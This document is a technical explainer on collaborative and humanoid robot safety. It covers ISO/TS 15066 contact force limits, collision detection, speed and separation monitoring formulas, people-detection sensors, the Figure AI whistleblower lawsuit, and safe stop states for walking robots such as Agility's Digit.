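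Adding still more mass to the robot barely lowers the permitted speed for an impact on a chest that is free to move. That speed never falls below 0.28 metres per second, because the impact moves only 40 kg of the body, however heavy the robot is.

If the chest is against a wall, it can't move away, so the calculation treats the human mass as infinite and μ equals the robot's effective mass. The lower clamping limit of 140 N also applies. The permitted speed falls to 0.23 metres per second for the 15 kg robot and 0.11 for the 64.5 kg one. The following table uses ISO/TS 15066 values for several body regions and a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg.

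| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Force limit, brief / clamped (N) | Permitted speed, brief (m/s) | Permitted speed, clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 75 | 0.6 | 280 / 140 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| Forearm | 40 | 2 | 320 / 160 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 220 / 110 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 280 / 140 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Lower leg | 60 | 75 | 260 / 130 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

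The highest permitted speed in the table is for a free hand, which is light and recoils when struck. The limit for a clamped hand is only a tenth of that speed. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the force limit for clamping while using the same moving mass for the body part as in free contact. That would permit 0.67 metres per second for a clamped hand, about five times the value in the table. Their criticism seems right, since a clamped hand can't recoil.

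Few industrial robots can identify which part of the body they are about to hit, according to Zanella and colleagues. Without that information, the governor has to apply the strictest limit for any contact that could happen. A single gap where a hand could get trapped can slow the whole application to 0.13 metres per second, so removing the gap is often worthwhile.

### What the model leaves out

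The model assumes the collision happens along a straight line, tissue behaves like a perfect spring, and nothing else pushes on either mass. Real tissue stiffens as it compresses, and a motor may keep pushing after contact. The model also ignores energy lost to friction, which makes its estimates somewhat conservative.

ISO/TS 15066 justifies its formula by assuming that the robot and the body don't bounce apart after the collision. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption isn't needed. Real collisions are partly elastic, but the force peaks before any rebound begins, so the permitted speed is the same whether or not the robot and the body bounce apart.

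The robot's effective mass is harder to determine. It depends on posture and on the direction of the blow. With M as the matrix that describes the inertia of the joints, J as the matrix that relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point, and u as the direction of contact, the effective mass is:

m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

A stretched arm has a small effective mass when it strikes sideways, because its joints can yield, but a very large one when it thrusts along its own length, because they can hardly yield at all. Experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues found that the rule of using half the moving mass is often too cautious but misses a hazard in some postures. This is a problem for a robot with a learned policy because nobody knows in advance which postures it will take. The governor can recalculate the effective mass continuously from the joint angles or use the worst value across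 all the postures it allows.

### Detecting a collision

Speed limits keep the force of the initial impact within an acceptable range, but they don't release a person who is trapped. The robot has to detect the contact to do that.

Some arms have a torque sensor in each joint, usually a metal part that twists slightly under load and carries strain gauges to measure the twist. Others calculate the torque from the motor current. Either way, most of the torque comes from the arm's own weight and movement, so the controller has to subtract it. The torque due to outside contact is:

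τ_contact = M × acceleration + τ_speed + τ_gravity + τ_friction − τ_motor

Here τ_speed covers forces that depend on how fast the joints turn. If the result exceeds a threshold, the controller treats it as a collision. Acceleration is hard to measure cleanly, so many controllers compare the arm's actual momentum with the momentum the motors and gravity should have produced.

Every drive already measures motor current, so using it to estimate contact force adds little cost. But friction in the gears varies with temperature, load and wear, and an error in the friction estimate can't be distinguished from a light touch. A sensor on the output side of the gears avoids most of this problem.

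A joint that can reliably detect contact torques only above 5 newton-metres would detect a push of 10 N on a hand half a metre away, but a finger caught five centimetres from the joint would have to take 100 N before the joint detected it. A force that points straight through the joint's axis produces no torque there, so another joint has to detect it. Two people pushing on the same link from opposite sides can cancel out each other's torque.

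Collision detection has little time to reduce the peak force of the initial impact. The force peaks 33 milliseconds after contact in the chest example, and after about 4 milliseconds when the same robot strikes a free hand. Even if the controller notices the collision within a few milliseconds, the brakes or motors need longer to slow a heavy arm. A fast detector can shorten the time a person is clamped from seconds to a fraction of a second, but the force of a brief impact still has to be limited mainly by limiting the robot's speed.

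### Limits in the drives and in the mechanics

The drives can cap torque as well as speed. If the robot's hand is half a metre from a joint, a cap of 70 newton-metres above what the joint needs to hold the arm up limits a steady push to 140 N. But if a person's arm gets caught ten centimetres from the joint, the same torque presses on it with 700 N. No single cap suits every point on the robot's arm, so designers also have to leave gaps wide enough that nothing gets trapped, or cover them so that nothing can enter.

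Some research controllers limit energy instead. In one method, the controller tracks an energy budget called a virtual energy tank. It subtracts each joule it puts into the movement, and when the budget runs out, it can add no more energy. Zanella and colleagues describe an experiment in which a policy trained by trial and error learned to do its task within such a budget. The method is attractive for learned policies because it doesn't require anyone to understand them.

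The initial energy allowance is difficult to choose. Too little stops the task partway through, and too much lets the robot hit hard before the allowance runs out. Even a sensible total can be dangerous if the robot releases it all at once, so some versions also limit power, the energy released per second. Like any other limit, the energy allowance has to be implemented in the safety controller.

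Software can't change a mechanical limit. The most useful one is low moving mass, and the motors can account for a large share of that mass. A gearbox with a 100:1 reduction multiplies the inertia of the motor's rotor by 10,000 at the joint. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kilogram square metres then feels like a 4 kg mass to anyone struck half a metre from the joint.

A spring between the gearbox and the arm keeps that hidden mass out of the start of an impact. A slipping clutch does the same by letting the joint turn once the torque exceeds a set value, and it also limits the steady force on a clamped person, even if the drive fails at full torque. However, a spring can store energy and fling the arm faster than the motor could. The clutch has to hold the heaviest load without slipping, so on a strong robot its setting may be too high to protect anyone.

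Padding makes the contact less stiff. If the 15 kg robot wears a pad with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, the permitted speed for a chest impact rises from 0.54 to 1.3 metres per second. The pad would compress by 56 millimetres at the force limit, and it has to be thicker than that because a fully compressed pad gives almost no protection.

### Where force limits work badly

The same force does more damage on a smaller area, so ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force. According to IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force limits usually matter for broad contact with the robot's arm or with padding. The standard allows 240 newtons per square centimetre on the breastbone in a brief impact. A screwdriver tip with an area of 0.1 square centimetres reaches that pressure at 24 newtons. In the two-body model, the permitted speed then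 falls to 5 centimetres per second, and it would be close to zero for a knife.

Zanella and colleagues suggest using the true contact area where engineers know it, since twice the area permits twice the speed. This only works while pressure is the tighter limit, because the standard's force limit doesn't grow with the area. It is also risky when a learned policy decides what the robot picks up, because a speed that is safe with the broad, rounded gripper the governor was approved with may not be safe if the robot is holding scissors. Such a robot must either have no access to sharp objects or stop before it reaches people, as in speed and separation monitoring.

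A heavy payload adds to the robot's effective mass, which lowers the permitted speed. For the 15 kg robot, holding 10 kg lowers the limit for contact with the chest from 0.54 to 0.45 metres per second. A heavy payload also hides contact forces. An arm holding 10 kg pushes upwards with about 98 N to support the load. If the load slips out and the controller doesn't detect the loss, the arm can press upwards against a person with the same force.

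ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard for robot makers, has a separate clause on payload setting (ISO, 2025). In a factory, a technician can enter the weight of a known part, but a learned policy may pick up a box that nobody has weighed. If the policy's computer reports the weight, a false report can weaken the limit. To keep the limit independent of the policy, the safety controller has to measure the weight itself, or assume the heaviest permitted load when limiting speed and the lightest when limiting force.

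Contacts that are each harmless can be harmful in combination. If a person's back is to a wall and a humanoid presses each hand against their chest with 140 N, the total load on the chest is 280 N. A governor that checks each arm separately would allow this. When two arms close on a person from opposite sides, their speeds also add. These cases rarely arise with a single arm on a bench, but they are normal for a humanoid that carries large boxes.

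The Mainz volunteers were adults, so the evidence does not cover children. A gripper at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face, where the clamping limit is only 65 N. A show robot could therefore meet every chest limit and still be unsafe around families like those in Urumqi. ISO 10218-2 does not cover access by the public (ISO, 2025), and Hartmann and colleagues note that the other part of the standard similarly excludes service robots.

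Some contacts are neither a clamp nor a simple blow, such as an edge scraping along the skin. A draft ISO technical report on contact with any kind of machine (ISO, 2025) would put sliding contacts in their own group. It would cover the body only up to the shoulders, which leaves out the head. The draft went back to the committee before publication.

### Testing the finished robot

Calculated limits can be wrong, so engineers let the robot strike a measuring device. The device typically has a force sensor on a spring that imitates the stiffness of a body region, a soft layer that stands in for skin and flesh, and a film that records pressure. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes the instruments and their calibration. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2 now has an annex that covers the springs, the damping materials and how to measure the worst case.

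Finding the worst case takes judgement. If the robot runs a fixed program, an integrator can watch its cycle and test the places where it comes close to a table edge or a person's usual position. Hartmann and colleagues hope that simulations will identify the dangerous places and reduce the number of physical tests.

A learned policy does not repeat a fixed cycle, so the contact force test has to cover the fastest motion, heaviest load and worst posture that the governor permits, even if the policy has never combined them. This makes the test more severe, but the results remain valid when developers retrain the policy, as long as the hardware, tools and governor stay the same.

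### Is low energy enough?

Some robot makers think that modest speed and strength remove most of the danger. "We don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space," Brad Porter said of Cobot's walking-speed robots in the report carried by Mint. According to the same report, humanoid makers know of no one their robots have seriously hurt or killed.

There is much truth in this view, since a light arm is safer in every case that the two-body model covers. But the standard's chest limit allows little mass at walking speed. An unpadded robot moving at one metre per second may have an effective mass of only about 3.4 kg. At 1.4 metres per second, a normal human walking pace, that falls to 1.7 kg. A wheeled robot with a battery and two arms weighs many times as much, so it needs padding or has to slow down before contact.

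Low energy also doesn't guarantee low pressure. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball delivering the same energy causes little or none. Low-energy design therefore removes most of the risk for light, blunt robots that can't trap anyone. It can also reduce the risk from a 90 kg humanoid that has to lift heavy boxes, but that robot still needs the governor.

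Like Agility's logged hours, the clean record is weak evidence because few humanoids work close to people yet. It also depends on companies knowing about incidents and reporting them, which is one of the issues in a lawsuit against the American humanoid maker Figure AI.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

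Futurism reports his claim that, in impact tests, the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He also estimated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. According to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, he says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. The law firm DDG adds that the robot narrowly missed an employee, and that he accuses Figure of having had no formal system for recording near misses.

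The speed needed to reach "twenty times" the limit depends heavily on the body region and the test set-up. For the chest limit for brief contact, the 15 kg robot would have to move at almost 11 metres per second, which is very fast for an arm. For the 130 N forehead limit, it would need only about 1.7 metres per second against a fixed measuring device with the stiffness that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to the skull. The linear model is unreliable at such forces, but it shows that an ordinary robot could produce the alleged result if the test represented a trapped head.

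Gruendel also says he urged the company to keep a certified emergency stop. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that Figure dropped the certification work, and that it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. An emergency stop could not have reduced the force in the impact tests, because nobody can press a button within a few hundredths of a second. It is most useful when a robot keeps striking or has somebody trapped.

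Figure denies the allegations. Thubron reports that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court. No ruling on them has been reported.

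## How are speed and distance limits around people calculated?

Under the contact limits, a robot holding a screwdriver can barely move, and one carrying a heavy box must move slowly. Such robots can work faster if they never touch anyone while moving. Speed and separation monitoring prevents this contact by slowing or stopping the robot early enough that it is stationary before it can reach a person. The governor compares the measured distance to the nearest person with the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop in time.

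### The formula, term by term

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 named this method but gave no details. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, provided them in 2016. The contents list of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 marks the annex on separation distance as normative, meaning binding, and the annex with the contact limits as only informative (ISO, 2025).

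For constant speeds before braking, the formula is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot begins to brake, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. If no sensor measures the person's speed v_h, engineers assume the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

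The second term is the distance the robot travels at its full speed v_r during the reaction time, and S_s is its stopping distance. The intrusion allowance C covers how far a hand or arm can reach past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second and brakes uniformly to a halt in 0.3 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second, so it travels 0.15 metres before stopping. The table adds up the terms for a fast and a slow reaction.

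| Term | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Uncertainty of the person's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Uncertainty of the robot's position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.24 m** | **2.28 m** |

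The intrusion allowance depends heavily on the sensor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule for light curtains from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards: C = 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 40 millimetres, the allowance is 208 millimetres, close to the value in the example. A laser scanner near the floor detects only legs, and a person can lean over the monitored area. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 therefore sets a larger allowance for horizontal scanning, about 1.08 metres at a height of 30 centimetres. That would raise the total in the example from 1.24 to 2.12 metres.

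The assumed 1.6 metres per second is a walking speed, and ISO 13855 uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching arm. A child running at 3 metres per second is faster than both and would require a separation distance of 1.80 metres in the first example.

ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies to it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that a new edition came into force in November 2024. The new edition has two additions that matter for robots that move around. Designers must count how far the hazard moves relative to the person after the safeguard has responded, and the standard also covers separation distances that change during operation.

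### Why latency takes up so much floor

The slower reaction adds 1.04 metres to the required separation, even though the robot brakes just as hard. Until braking begins, the person and robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. The area to keep clear around the robot's hand grows from about 4.8 to 16.3 square metres. If the workplace has room for only 1.24 metres of separation, a robot with the slower reaction can move at only 9 centimetres per second.

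A camera and a large neural network could easily take half a second to detect a person. The calculation has to use the longest delay, not the average, so a program that usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5 needs the full 2.28 metres, unless a watchdog stops the robot whenever a result is late.

The learned policy's computing time doesn't count toward the robot's reaction time, because the stop signal bypasses the policy. A robot controlled by a VLA that takes half a second to choose an action can still have a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

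Published calculations can greatly underestimate how long a robot takes to react and how far it travels while braking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors that detect nearby objects, calculates a separation distance of 236 millimetres for a UR10e arm at 5 metres per second, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty of the person's position. It takes the entire reaction time to be two cycles of the control loop, or 4 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for sensing. It also assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 50 millimetres. Braking uniformly from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds takes 250 millimetres, more than the calculated separation. To stop within 50 millimetres in that time, the arm could be moving at only 1 metre per second when it starts to brake.

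A governor can enforce such values instead of relying on them. ISO 10218-1 covers safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance (ISO, 2025). These functions make the controller slow the robot whenever stopping from its current speed would take too long or require too much distance. Manufacturers of robots without these functions have to measure stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, payload and reach, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

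Measured values also go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) names heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors as causes. In its example, the required separation rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres when the robot reacts 60 milliseconds more slowly, its brakes weaken and the position uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres. The weaker brakes add 0.70 metres and the slower reaction adds 0.16. Maintenance staff therefore have to repeat the stopping tests, because checking only the computing delays would miss the weaker brakes.

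### From distance to permitted speed

The same formula can be solved for speed. If the robot can brake at a constant rate a, the person is at distance d, and L is the sum of the last three terms (C, Z_d and Z_r), the highest permitted speed is:

v = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (d − L)) − a × T_r − v_h

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) call this the classical rule in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. With the example's values, where a is 3.3 metres per second squared, the rule gives these limits.

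| Distance to the person | Permitted speed, reaction 0.1 s | Permitted speed, reaction 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 0.38 m/s | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 0.71 m/s | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 1.28 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.76 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 2.58 m/s | 1.53 m/s |

Many factories use a coarser version with three zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a robot that runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down in the yellow and stops in the red. A scanner can detect which zone the person is in with a few fixed fields, without measuring the distance precisely.

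A straight ramp, on which speed rises evenly with distance, lies between the two. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) preferred a ramp partly because a safety assessor can understand it easily. A ramp can also be cautious, since the exact curve flattens as distance grows and a straight line between two permitted points always lies below it. For example, a line from standstill at 0.51 metres to full speed at 1.24 metres gives 0.45 metres per second at 0.84 metres, where the formula would allow 0.50.

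The robot does not always have to stop when someone comes close. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats both separation monitoring and force limiting as limits on speed. A robot with blunt surfaces can move fast while people are far away and slow down to its contact limit before anyone reaches it. The 15 kg robot from the contact calculations could then keep moving at 0.13 metres per second, even where a hand might get trapped.

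### Monitoring the robot's own motion

All these calculations assume that the robot moves at the speed in the formula. The governor has to measure the robot's actual speed itself, because checking only the commands would miss a slipping belt, a bug in the motion controller or a joint that overshoots under a heavy load.

The safety controller calculates each joint's speed from successive readings of the joint's two position sensors. If the sensors are on opposite sides of the gears, comparing their readings also reveals a slipping gearbox. The controller then combines the joint speeds with the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments to calculate the position and speed of the elbow, hand and tool. This step is necessary because the same joint speed can produce different hand speeds. If the shoulder turns at one radian per second, the hand moves at 1 metre per second when the arm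 is stretched out and the hand is 1 metre from the shoulder, but at 0.3 metres per second when the arm is folded and the hand is 0.3 metres away.

Position limits work in the same way. A joint limit can keep an elbow from swinging out over an aisle, and a workspace limit keeps the whole arm inside a set boundary. The robot in the first example travels 25 centimetres between the trigger and standstill, so the controller has to trigger the stop at least that far inside the boundary. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 also includes dynamic limits, which change during operation. For instance, when a scanner detects someone on the left, the controller could confine the arm to the right half of its workspace.

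In a monitored standstill, the drives stay powered and hold the arm in place, and the safety controller removes the torque if a joint moves more than a small tolerance. The robot can then resume quickly once the person leaves. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard requires PL d or SIL 2 for the safety functions of most robots, but only PL b or SIL 1 for a new class of small ones. These have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second.

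The calculated speed can still be wrong when two joint sensors give matching readings. If a technician fits a tool 20 centimetres longer than the one entered in the settings, both channels underestimate the speed of its tip. On a mobile robot, joint sensors do not measure the movement of the base, so the controller has to add the base's speed from other sensors. If it uses wheel sensors, the value will be wrong when a wheel slips. ISO 10218-2 explicitly excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, so designers of these robots have to find requirements for the base's motion elsewhere.

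Even the stopping time is uncertain for a walking humanoid because it depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The robot can also walk towards the light curtain while a person approaches from the other side. To account for this, the study restricts the robot's route and commanded speed, and it presents the resulting distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified value. A robot that may fall while stopping needs additional space.

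### Sensors for detecting people

No common sensor detects every part of a person in every place. The table lists typical ratings, but individual models differ.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss | Typical rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | Legs or bodies crossing a flat plane, over several metres | Arms above the plane, people behind objects | PL d |
| Light curtain | A finger, hand or body breaking its beams | Anyone already inside the area | PL e |
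| Safety-rated radar | Moving bodies in a volume, through dust or smoke | Very still people, exact position | PL d |
| 3D ultrasound | Objects in a volume, including glass and dark surfaces | Soft materials that absorb sound | Designs aim for PL d |
| Sensing skin | Touch, or a body a few centimetres away | Anyone farther away | PL d or e |

The rating covers failures of the device, not gaps in what it can detect. A working PL d scanner will still miss a hand above its scanning plane. Designers have to deal with these gaps through scanner placement, a second type of sensor or a larger intrusion allowance.

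A laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light and times their reflections. It suits wheeled robots because it needs no fixed posts, but it generally can't distinguish a leg from a pallet, so it stops the robot for both. A light curtain reacts faster and can detect smaller objects, but it only guards a fixed boundary, so people inside it need another form of protection.

Radar is useful where sawdust or steam would block a scanner's view. Some radar sensors detect a motionless person by their breathing, which gives a much weaker signal than walking. Metal surfaces can create false radar reflections. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes with several microphones to locate objects in three dimensions. An echo from an object 5 metres away returns in 29 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most robots. Compressed-air noise and draughts can disturb the echoes.

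A sensing skin covers the robot, so shelves and pallets can't block its view, but its short range limits the robot's speed. With a range of 20 centimetres, a reaction time of 20 milliseconds and the same braking as in the example, the robot could move at only about 0.31 metres per second towards a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, even with no other allowances. A skin is therefore most useful as a second layer for close work.

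Sensors that monitor a volume raise the question of how to measure the distance to a curved boundary. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes tests with a sensor above a robot that monitored a cylinder with a cone on top. In virtual reality, volunteers at an assembly station took turns with the robot at a turntable. The researchers used the tests to examine how ISO 13855 applies to such zones, and later studied how people might bypass the zones. Safety-rated cameras can also monitor a volume, but those that use machine learning to recognise people raise separate questions about missed detections.

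### The Mantis MR-1

Mantis Robotics claims to have built the whole function into a fast arm, the MR-1. In a press release of 24 February 2026, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, the company calls it the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with this certification. The arm lifts 5 kg, reaches 900 millimetres and moves at up to 10 metres per second. Built-in sensors measure the distance to moving objects, and the arm adjusts its speed accordingly. The company says the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to PL d.

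Mantis Robotics names SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing group SGS, as the certifier, but its release doesn't include a statement from SGS Fimko, a certificate number or the edition of the standards. The certification is therefore only the company's claim until the certifier's record confirms its scope. The release also omits the reaction time, stopping time and detection range, which are needed to calculate a separation distance.

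A speed of 10 metres per second is plausible because a fixed arm can't travel beyond its reach, however fast it moves. If the arm always stops within 0.4 seconds of a person crossing the limit, the person walks at most 0.64 metres in that time. Adding the arm's reach of 0.9 metres and the example's allowances for intrusion and the person's position gives 1.84 metres from the base. The arm could therefore run at full speed while everyone stays farther away than that, provided it can brake within 0.3 seconds.

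An ISO 10218-1 certificate can't support the company's claim of "safe-out-of-the-box", because that part of the standard covers the robot before anyone fits a tool or builds a workplace around it. For this reason, ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" and says that only a complete application can qualify as collaborative. The number of safety functions is also a poor measure of safety, since one badly placed sensor can defeat several of them.

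### What the distance costs in output

Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. A wide protective field lets the robot move fast, but passing people keep walking into it, and each time the robot stops and restarts. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. The drives, fixture and workpiece limit how hard a large robot can brake.

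One method proposes a scanner field after observing a workplace over several shifts. A camera records where people walk, and software replays these paths against each possible field to count the stops it would have caused. The software then looks for the best compromise between time lost to stops and time lost to slower movement. A safety engineer reviews the proposed field before anyone installs it. The camera isn't used to stop the robot, so its errors can lead to a poor proposal but can't disable the scanner.

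In one factory cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Across two working cells, productivity rose by 9% on average. Two cells are a small sample, and the companies' confidentiality agreements prevent full publication of the data, but the results come from real production.

Slowing the robot gradually may recover more of the time lost to safety limits. Bajrami and colleagues cite laboratory work by Scalera and colleagues, whose controller continuously recalculates the safety zones and plans the fastest possible stop. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed implementation of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with another method that adjusts its zones. Those tests assumed that the system knew the person's posture, which is much harder to measure on a cluttered factory floor.

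Graded slowing can still greatly reduce a robot's output when someone works close to it for hours. Parma and colleagues simulated a little over four hours of pick-and-place work using recorded human movements. Under the classical speed rule, the robot averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps. With a predictive controller that used the person's measured speed and acceleration and could deviate slightly from the planned path, it averaged 81% and completed 789 laps. The number of laps rose by a factor of 19, but the average speed rose only by a factor of about five. The paper doesn't explain this mismatch, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

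The faster controller also missed about 7% of its waypoints. In tests on a real arm, the robot sometimes moved towards the person even when the predicted separation was below the minimum, because the person approached faster than expected and the arm couldn't reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety allowance for such cases, which would reduce the speed gain.

A factory may not want to change an approved system even when the gain is proven. Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond the two companies, and both companies were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In the German survey, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell with new data.

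## What should the robot do when stopping is itself dangerous?

Engineers calculate separation distances on the assumption that a robot does no more harm once it has stopped. That holds for most factory arms, but it can fail for an arm that has trapped someone or a humanoid that stops mid-stride and falls on the person it stopped to avoid. Engineers therefore have to choose the safe state as carefully as the limit that triggers it.

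### Three ways to stop

EN 60204-1, a European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes the motors' power at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the robot, then removes their power. A category 2 stop also brakes the robot but leaves the power on.

| | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a load | May sag before the brakes close | Slows down, then the brakes hold it | Motors hold the arm and the load |
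| Arm pressing on a person | Brakes lock it, still pressing | The same, unless it backs off before losing power | Can back off or yield |
| Two-legged robot | Falls | Falls unless it first reaches a pose that needs no power | Stands and keeps balancing |

If power to a raised arm is cut and its brakes take a tenth of a second to close, the arm could drop about 5 centimetres in that time if the gears have little friction. In a category 1 stop, the brakes can close before the motors lose torque, so the arm hardly moves. Closed brakes hold the arm without power or software, which is why "power off" is a safe state for most fixed arms. The load is safe only if the gripper also holds without power, as a spring-closed gripper does and a simple suction cup does not.

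If a robot arm is pressing on someone's chest with 140 N when its brakes lock, it keeps pressing. At the chest stiffness given in ISO/TS 15066, backing off by only 5.6 millimetres would remove the force, but the arm needs power to move. The controller should therefore reverse the arm briefly before stopping it, or let the joints yield so that the person can push it away. If the power is already off, someone has to release the brakes by hand while supporting the arm.

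A two-legged robot stays upright only because its leg motors keep correcting its lean. If we treat a robot 1.8 metres tall as a rigid, uniform pole leaning by 5 degrees, it hits the floor about 1.3 seconds after losing power, with its head moving at more than 7 metres per second. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types, and the largest group, with 18 events, is falls onto a person. The counts don't show how often these falls happen per hour of work.

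Keeping the power on conflicts with ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, which accepts only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by researchers at Siemens, tentatively compares a humanoid's balanced standstill to category 1. Category 2 seems a better fit, because the motors have to stay powered for as long as the robot stands.

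### How Digit's emergency stop changed

Agility Robotics has described learning this with its humanoid Digit. Up to the third generation, the robot's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop, so a person had to notice the danger and press a button in time.

The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell when it lost contact with that controller. A factory arm that loses the signal stops harmlessly, but Digit's fall created a danger that the communication fault alone might not have.

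The next version had an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Digit also stops this way if it loses communication, and the customer's staff can intervene with a handheld control pendant. Automation World reported in 2025 that the onboard controller's safety functions meet PL d. None of these accounts specifies the robot's pose when the power goes off, and if it were still standing, the category 1 stop would only have delayed the fall.

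Agility did not consider these additions enough to guarantee people's safety. It has kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers.

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as its first model for work without barriers. It weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU. When its sensors detect people, it is supposed to move around them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller is meant to trigger the response if someone gets too close. Yeniçağ's *İnsansı robot Agility Digit 5, insanı görünce çömelecek* gives the responses by distance. The robot changes its route when a person is far away, pauses to give way, and lowers itself into a sitting position when someone is very close. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space at a safe distance and does not include physical contact.

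These functions have been announced, but techAU notes that Digit 5 still has to be certified, and the CE mark it needs for the European market is only expected. Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker* mentions that Agility reported passing a field safety inspection at a customer's site, but that inspection predates Digit 5, so it isn't evidence about the new functions.

Agility has also pushed back its schedule. In an earlier release, published by 01net as *Agility Robotics Becomes Agility, Expanding Its Reach Across Emerging Use Cases*, the company said it was "on track" to deliver such a robot in 2026. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Agility now plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of the year.

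### When balance becomes part of the safety function

If the safe state is standing still, the safety function includes whatever keeps the robot standing. The Siemens researchers examined this with a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain and an emergency stop button signal a safety controller, which radios a stop command to the robot. A program on the G1's computer receives it and commands the walking policy to halt and balance. The robot is also supposed to stand still if the radio link fails, which would avoid a fall like Digit's.

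Engineers can rate the safety of the equipment outside the robot by ordinary methods. In a Siemens reference design for a conventional emergency stop, the button and its wiring contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety controller contributes 5. The last part is a pair of contactors, heavy switches that cut the motors' power. A balancing robot would fall without power, so it has to use its walking policy to stop instead. Nobody has a failure rate for that policy, and the computer that runs it isn't safety-rated. Researchers have called this the "fail-passive gap", because conventional safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless.

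Failure rates along a chain add up. To reach PL d, the whole chain has to stay below 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours. The first two links account for only about 6 of these, so better sensors or a better safety controller would hardly help. That leaves almost all of the allowance for the balance controller, but it would still have to let the robot fall less than about once in a million hours.

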